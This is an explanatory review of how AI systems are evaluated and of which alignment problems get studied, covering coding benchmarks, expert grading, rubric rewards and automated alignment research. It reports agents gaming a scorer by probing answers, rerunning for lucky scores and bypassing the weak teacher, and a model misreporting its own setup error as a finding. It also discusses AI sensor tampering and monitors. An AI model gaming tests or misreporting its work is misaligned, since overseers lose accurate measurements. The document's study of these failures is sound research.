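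The reviewers also assessed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even a perfect repair might therefore not satisfy a particular reviewer. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for how strict the reviewers were with human work. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed these faults.

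The size of the adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the model in the example would score 62% instead of 50%, and if it were 81%, the model would score 42%. In both cases, maintainers would be stricter than the tests.

METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but it considers this evidence weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time.

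METR made approval easier by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally demand. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR concludes that scores can mislead people about how useful an agent is, but not that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

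### Why OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty problems from the original benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, from which OpenAI selected 500. The automatic score therefore depended on a lot of human work, much like ImageNet's.

It was not enough. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

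- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

So about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were extremely difficult or impossible to pass honestly. A model that solved all the others would score 84%, only slightly above the record at the time, 80.9%.

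OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Given short hints, GPT-5.2 recalled one original repair exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task description from little more than its identification number. Higher scores could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI published evidence against its own model and benchmark.

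METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests rejected good work. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one of the main reasons for such repeated failures.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair can pass. The 57-point rise fits Wei's claim, but part of it may come from faulty tests.

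### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' standards into an automatic score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks, so the work took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

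Every task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, faults for which the maintainer would refuse the patch outright. If cᵢ is 1 when a patch meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, then

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ if the patch clears every blocker, and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The agent also has to write its own tests. The grading program runs these on the old, faulty code, and if they pass, they would not have caught the fault. Another check limits which files the agent may change. A language model can adapt the official tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good patch is not rejected because of a name like `get_annotation`. A model judge grades readability and design.

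In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would have passed the patch. But if a programmer later changed where warnings go, the lines would end up in different places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

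Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, made the standard stricter, with 43% more blockers and tasks that require larger changes. It also tests thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both without being told. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November.

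Cognition made its SWE-2 model by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning on coding. The table compares the two models' results, as a small check on whether reinforcement learning helps with more than passing tests.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |
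| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |

The gain was as large on FrontierCode as on the other benchmarks, and it persisted on version 2.0, which appeared seven weeks after SWE-2. The extra training evidently did more than teach the model the quirks of one set of tests. But Cognition made both SWE-2 and FrontierCode, so it may have trained the model with similar standards in mind.

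FrontierCode's rubric contains the maintainers' judgement, and a program applies it to every later model's patches without a maintainer looking at them. The benchmark therefore has an automatic score, even though it measures something that depends on human judgement. The obvious way to test it would be to use METR's method, which is to give maintainers fresh patches without saying who wrote them or how they scored, and see whether they accept those that passed.

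### Experts as judges again

Other groups have gone back to having people grade each result. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, which tests models on the kinds of documents and other work professionals produce. Experts write the tasks in private, which reduces the risk of leaks, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

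The reviewers often disagree. According to notes from the podcast Justified Posteriors, two people agreed about which piece of work was better only 70% of the time. Suppose that one piece really is better and that each reviewer independently recognises it with probability q. Then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7,

which gives q ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such reviewers would be right about 91% of the time, at three times the cost. If part of the disagreement is a matter of taste, adding reviewers will measure the average taste more accurately but will not produce a right answer.

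Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own work. Early in 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argued for more subjective grading of realistic tasks, because standard benchmarks kept having the same limitations. In October, the group gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results with the criteria it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria.

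The 65% figure doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job, because every one of the tasks would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. This fits Wei's claim, although clearly defined tasks may also be easier for other reasons.

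*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for newer models on the test. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks, so hand grading revealed a difference that the index did not. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to use them for this grading.

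The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects which tasks were kept. Before the October report, Epoch AI had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If the group drops tasks as models master them, models will always fail the ones that remain.

The next table shows who paid for the human judgement in these evaluations and what another group would need to repeat them.

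| Evaluation | Who judges a new answer | Who paid for the human work | What a repeat would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | a program | OpenAI, for selecting the problems | computing time |
| METR's comparison | project maintainers | METR, by the hour, with bonuses for good reviews | willing maintainers |
| FrontierCode | a program and a model judge | Cognition | Cognition's help, because the tasks are private |
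| GDPval | trained reviewers | OpenAI | reviewers from many professions |
| Epoch AI's tests | people applying staff standards | Epoch AI | similar tasks and experienced staff |

METR's study is the easiest of the judged studies to repeat because the projects and their history are public. A repeat would still need new maintainers, who might be stricter or more lenient. FrontierCode is private, which protects it from leaks but makes it hard for outsiders to check. Cognition offers to test other developers' models, but it also sells coding agents that compete with them. Epoch AI's review, *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives that version the verdict "Not enough info".

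A permanent judging operation costs far more than a single study. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Researcher, Evaluations* offers $115,000 to $200,000 a year for someone to run tests on "hard-to-grade tasks" and automate parts of the evaluation. A year's salary in that range would have paid for the final judging of the 2022 Minecraft contest eight to 13 times.

Companies have found the money because they need to know whether a model can do useful work, which coding benchmarks no longer show. Their interest is uneven across occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 benchmarks that current models have not yet mastered, and counts an occupation as covered if they include at least five test questions on one of its tasks. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They also cover five of seven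 legal occupations, where good work is hard to score by program, so the lack of an automatic check doesn't fully explain the gap. Much healthcare work is also physical, and the people who build benchmarks are familiar with many computing jobs.

Some groups choose benchmark subjects by expected profit. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. The paper's own benchmark has 206 tasks, written with 14 specialist partners, in fields where the group expects expensive models to matter most, such as chip design and finance. It leaves out government and real estate. Commercial value can evidently lead a group to build a benchmark for work that is costly to judge, but it can also lead the group to neglect work that few customers would pay a model to do.

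### Training on tasks without a check

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to grade it. They write criteria for each task, a model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Training is otherwise unchanged. For a question about a headache, the rubric might give five points for listing the danger signs, three for a safe dose of painkiller and two for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns seven of the ten points, so its reward is 0.7.

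Unlike pass-or-fail checks, partial marks let the model learn when none of the eight answers is fully right, because the better ones still earn higher rewards. In principle, the method could be applied to almost any task that people can describe. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects writers to attach checklists on which several language models certify that a document's facts are accurate, its argument is consistent and its main idea is new. A judge that can fill in such a checklist could also supply rewards.

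But training is much less forgiving of a bad judge than evaluation is. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and also accepts a fraction f of the bad ones. If the model gives a good answer with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are bad is

(1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f].

With f at 5%, this is about 5% for a task the model gets right half the time. For a task it gets right 2% of the time, it is 71%, so the training would mostly reinforce mistakes. f also rises once the model produces a kind of bad answer that the judge accepts, because training makes that kind more common. Unit tests with gaps have the same weakness, but a model judge can also be misled by padding, confident language or a flattering tone. Something similar may have happened at WMT in 2025, when the system that led the automatic rankings placed much lower with human judges.

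FrontierCode shows how much checking a rubric needs to be reliable. Each task's author had to try to get a good score with a bad patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then write a valid but unusual patch to see whether the rubric rejected it. Cognition's agent looked for further loopholes. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to make sure that their scores were well spread, and several reviewers could send the task back.

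At 40 hours each, 10,000 training tasks of this standard would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person. Developers can have a language model write the rubrics instead, but its criteria may miss the same faults that a model judge misses. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs none of this work, so developers can collect such problems by the thousand.

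## Which alignment problems get studied

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The most direct test would be to release a system and see whether it ever acts against those intentions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this test is unsafe for an advanced system, which might do great harm before anyone noticed a problem. Alignment researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the advanced system. Researchers who make models more capable seldom face this difficulty, because they can train a model, run a benchmark and try again.

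Alignment problems differ in how researchers can recognise success. Some have a score that most researchers accept. In a refusal test, researchers send a model harmful requests, often disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model to break its rules), and count how many it refuses. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, which imitates people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers know the right answers, so they can compute

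performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on the right answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Other alignment problems can be scored only by a disputed proxy. An honesty benchmark can compare a model's answers under pressure with its answers in a neutral setting, but the neutral answers may not reflect the information stored in the model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has many competing measures of a good explanation.

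No program can compute what goals an AI ought to have, or whether a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) is sound. Researchers can only argue about such questions, and if two experts disagree about a safety case, there is no answer key to show who is right.

### Papers and grants by area

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts the AI safety papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers, classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety and assigned each of those to one of 17 areas. The table groups the areas by how researchers usually judge success. The original count does not use this grouping, which is rough because papers within an area judge success in different ways.

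| Usual basis for judging success | Areas | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| an accepted score | adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards | 783 | 34% |
| a score in some papers, a disputed proxy in others | alignment training, scalable oversight, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring and five smaller areas | 825 | 35% |
| a disputed proxy | interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| argument | agent foundations, policy, strategy, AI welfare | 63 | 3% |

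The 3% is weaker evidence of avoidance than it looks, because these conferences mostly publish experiments and proofs. The count leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much of the argument about goals and strategy appears.

Interpretability, the largest area of alignment research, has no agreed score. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, which had been the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Researchers who simply followed accepted scores would not have made this shift. Interpretability researchers may still be avoiding human judgement, though less visibly, by reporting whatever a program can measure.

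Most of the people choosing which alignment problems to study are now outside the specialist safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The newcomers presumably respond to the same publication incentives as other machine learning researchers.

Funding data is less complete. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* examines grants from Open Philanthropy, which safety papers credit far more often than any other charitable funder. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $28 million for technical safety research, of which about $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks. The analysis sorted most grants by name alone, with some acknowledged errors, and a single call for proposals can account for much of one year's total. Larger sums have followed, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*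 lists them by funder, not by research area.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 areas and marked eight as favourites, including jailbreaks, backdoors and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a "high bar" for three others: conceptual work on AI risk, new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and more transparent model designs. A preference for work that funders can check could explain the high bar for the first two, which rest heavily on argument, but not for the third, because researchers can test a new model design by experiment. Open Philanthropy also said its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew.

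Funders may influence which problems researchers choose, or they may follow researchers' choices. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of 18 research directions since 2005, finds that either money or research attention usually comes first and the other follows years later.

### Learning from people, tested on games

Shah and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers studying learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements train the system, typically used video games and simulated robots that already had a reward function. The agent learned from comparisons or demonstrations without seeing the reward, and the researchers then used the reward to score it.

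This could make a method look better than it was. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even agents that learned only from curiosity scored well. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, one learner received the same reward at every moment, which gave it no information about the goal. It still reached 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score. A robot that stays upright longer collects more points, so the learner could get from the environment much of what the feedback was supposed to teach.

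Paul Christiano and colleagues ran most of their 2017 experiments on human preferences in environments with known rewards. But they also taught the Hopper robot to do a backflip, for which it had no reward function. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips, which took less than an hour. The evidence of success was a video in which anyone could see the robot flip. Researchers were evidently willing to take on a task without a score when they could judge the result at a glance. To compare methods, they went back to tasks with known rewards, a habit that BASALT was meant to change.

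### Alignment contests

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch on camera. If somebody steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the AI may know this while the people see nothing wrong. Contestants wrote proposals, and the organisers looked for cases where each would fail.

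The contest received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, plus some honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,390 per proposal, more than the $972 per paper in the ARC Prize's judged track of 2025. About one proposal in six won a prize. Entrants only had to write up an idea, not build or train anything. The contest suggests that people will work on an abstract problem for human judges when entering takes little effort and the odds of winning are good. It is weaker evidence about established machine learning researchers, since anyone could enter.

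The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. A program could plot accuracy against model size, but reviewers had to decide whether the task mattered. They awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest category. The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS that year asked contestants to work out which neural networks contained a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The organisers already knew the answers, so a program did all the scoring.

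Counting entries would not show which format researchers prefer, as with uploads and papers in the ARC Prize. The three contests also asked for different skills, so even counting the people who entered would not separate the effect of scoring from the effect of subject.

### Explanations that few researchers test on people

Explainable AI tries to give people reasons for a model's decisions that they can understand, such as the symptoms that led a program to suggest a diagnosis. The natural test is to show the explanations to the people who would use them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined how many papers do this. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. Three people assessed each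 of the 253 and found that 128 of them, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method on people.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search would miss a paper that described its user study only in the main text, or whose abstract called the participants "doctors". Earlier surveys of fewer papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user tests in a fifth of 300 conference papers and in eight of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. A share nearer 20% than 1% is plausible, but that would still be low for a field whose central claim is about human understanding. By comparison, 43% of the text generation papers from 2025 that Yang and colleagues surveyed included human evaluation.

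Explainability papers without a user test almost always reported the algorithm's performance instead, sometimes with a few sample explanations. Some argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

The cost of human evaluation probably explains part of the difference from text generation. Almost anyone can compare two stories, but an explanation meant for pilots has to be evaluated by pilots. Several papers used only two or three experts, and others used students instead. Of the 128 papers that tested people, 13 did not report how many took part. Some asked participants to choose between the new explanation and one with obvious grammatical or logical errors, a test that an automatic measure could replace with little loss.

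### When a safety score follows capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model, watch its safety score rise and present ordinary progress as safety research. The team's method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
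2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

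where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

Scores on two tests of how well models match human preferences correlated with capability at 0.79 for MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-part questions whose answers are judged by a model, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so by this measure the two alignment tests looked much like additional capability tests. Their scores also correlated with the amount of computing used in training, at 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues report high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, though not all.

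Arena scores come from human votes, but they still tracked capability, since people tend to prefer answers from a more capable model. Replacing an automatic score with human votes would therefore not be enough to measure safety separately from general progress.

The size of the Arena correlation is uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.82, which includes values that Ren and colleagues count as low (under 0.40). Models from the same company resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater. The MT-Bench correlation is more certain, with an interval of about 0.57 to 0.90.

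A more basic objection is that a correlation across existing models does not show what targeted training could achieve. Larger models may usually score better on honesty, but a researcher might find a way to make a small model more honest without making it more capable. The paper itself raises another defence of alignment research, that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its goals do. A capable model could then do well on familiar tests and competently pursue the wrong aim elsewhere. Ren and colleagues answer that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, but concede that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

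A score can also rise because training fits the test too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and measured their misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but the models did no better in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its misbehaviour on the test, although the training cases looked quite different from the test cases. A team with only the test score could not have told whether an improvement extended beyond the test.

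### Measurable problems or central ones

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *Safetywashing*, has long favoured problems that ordinary machine learning researchers can measure. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 essay series, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that the field advances when many people iterate on shared metrics. On this view, safety researchers who want the field's help should turn their worries into benchmarks that general progress won't solve anyway.

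In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) makes almost the opposite complaint, that most alignment researchers already choose tractable problems over central ones. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation holds even if nobody prefers easy problems. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. Anyone can see these results, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

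To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 100 people start on a hard problem, where each has a 5% chance of a visible result per year, and 100 start on an easier one, where the chance is 60%. Each year, everyone with a result stays and half of the others leave. The share that stays each year is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525 on the hard problem and 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80 on the easier one. After three years, about 14 people still work on the hard problem and 51 on the easier one. The result would be the same if the easier problem were also the more important one, as Wentworth acknowledges.

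Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. Someone who studies eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) will eventually notice that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Tampering would remove the feedback researchers normally use to test solutions. Seeing no obvious place to start, the researcher returns to an easier version of the problem and finds a reason to justify it. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he believes can see ways to make progress.

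This part of Wentworth's argument rests on guesses about other people's thoughts, with no survey or count to support it. One later reviewer on LessWrong wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because it is little use choosing an important problem if nobody can make progress on it. Another found the idea of flinching insightful, but argued that researchers can do great work by following their curiosity without working directly on the central problem. According to a comment under *The Field of AI Alignment*, theory declined because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered agent foundations (the mathematical study of goals and agency), in effect declared defeat, and many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless.

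Wentworth's account supports the view that researchers avoid problems because of difficulty and professional reward, more than because they dislike human judges. Bob may well use human judges in his debate experiments, and he stays because he gets results.

*Safetywashing*, which appeared a few months earlier, argues against approaches like Wentworth's. Ren and colleagues distrust research plans that start from a large risk and reason down to a specific problem. They list arguments for and against working on alignment, and conclude that such arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks will turn out to be distinct from capability. Wentworth's example of tampered sensors suggests a reply. If the danger is that an AI corrupts the measurements, a good measurement cannot show that researchers have solved the problem.

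Both arguments are based on real risks. Researchers who rely on argument may spend years on a distinction that makes no practical difference, and researchers who rely on benchmarks may improve a score that has little to do with the danger. Some problems that can't be measured at first become measurable later. For example, researchers discussed deceptive AI in theory for years before models became capable enough for experiments on it.

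### AI agents that do alignment research

AI agents now do some alignment research, starting with problems that have a score. An agent can try hundreds of ideas only if something can judge them at the same pace. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports an August 2026 experiment in which agents proposed 1,601 methods. At the $150 an hour that the team paid its human participants, one hour of expert review per method would have cost about $240,000. Training also requires many judgements, which favours verifiable rewards.

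Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the hours people spend on well-defined problems take time away from vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. Their team at Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training in April 2026 because a program can grade the outcome, which is not true of most alignment research.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task in which models predicted which of two chat answers people would prefer. Their best result recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97 of it within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their 112 hours would have cost a similar amount, $16,800.

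However, the agents used several tricks that the researchers had not predicted. Because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, they changed the answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. They also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they no longer needed the weak teacher.

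Tests in new settings were more informative. One of the agents' ideas also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

The August experiment covered ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to train small models, and several benchmarks scored each failure. For each benchmark, the team computed

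fraction closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so that raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.75 of the gap to a perfect result. They combined the fractions using a geometric mean, which multiplies k values and takes the k-th root. This punishes neglect of any one benchmark. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is consistent with what Kutasov and colleagues found.

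The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and the team reported the best. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the strongest human proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

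The methods behind the agents' gains may also have weakened the models' general abilities. The team rejected methods that clearly did so, but its check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop in all ten cases.

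In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap on automated audits, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released model. This suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least on failures that an audit can find.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The bigger limitation is that agents had nothing to optimise where no benchmark existed. Chen and colleagues warn that a failure may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. People would then have to decide what to measure, which Wen and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

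### Research that is hard to check

In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how far this automation could go. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, people ask whether a clear metric improved. Reducing a model's rate of flattery is an example.
- In "normal science", people interpret experiments and test predictions, or check mathematics. One alignment example is the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.
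- In conceptual research, people have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. Examples include defining agency, identifying new dangers and writing overall safety plans.

The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how deep it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because experiments and mathematics could test it.

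He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research. People have a good record of judging normal science, and alignment experiments on AI models run much faster than experiments in biology. He worries more about conceptual work, because philosophers and forecasters still disagree about many basic questions after long debate. He would automate the empirical work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. This plan depends on whether methods that work on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them.

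A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that alignment research can keep up with capability research. Developers can ultimately judge capability by something objective, such as revenue, and can recover from most failures. Alignment, however, depends on fallible human judgement, and a serious mistake may be permanent. If so, capability research may be easier to automate, whatever effort people put into alignment.

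Bowkis and colleagues are also less confident about the empirical part. Even an experiment with a clear score involves many judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a result. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. These mistakes could mislead everyone even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

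The difficulty grows when people combine many results into one safety case. In a simple example, one model in ten is dangerous, safe models pass every test, and each of five tests wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, a dangerous model passes all five with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, and a model that has passed them has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of being dangerous. If there is also a 5% chance that all five tests share a flaw that lets every dangerous model through, that risk rises to about 1 in 180. A safety case that assumed independence would then understate the risk more than a hundredfold, even if no single test result were wrong. Agents that share the same training may well share such flaws, and the 5% figure is itself a judgement.

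Carlsmith suggests ways to practise on conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people catch the mistakes. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce the results. Each proposal creates an answer key for work that normally has none, but the first covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody already knows how to plant.
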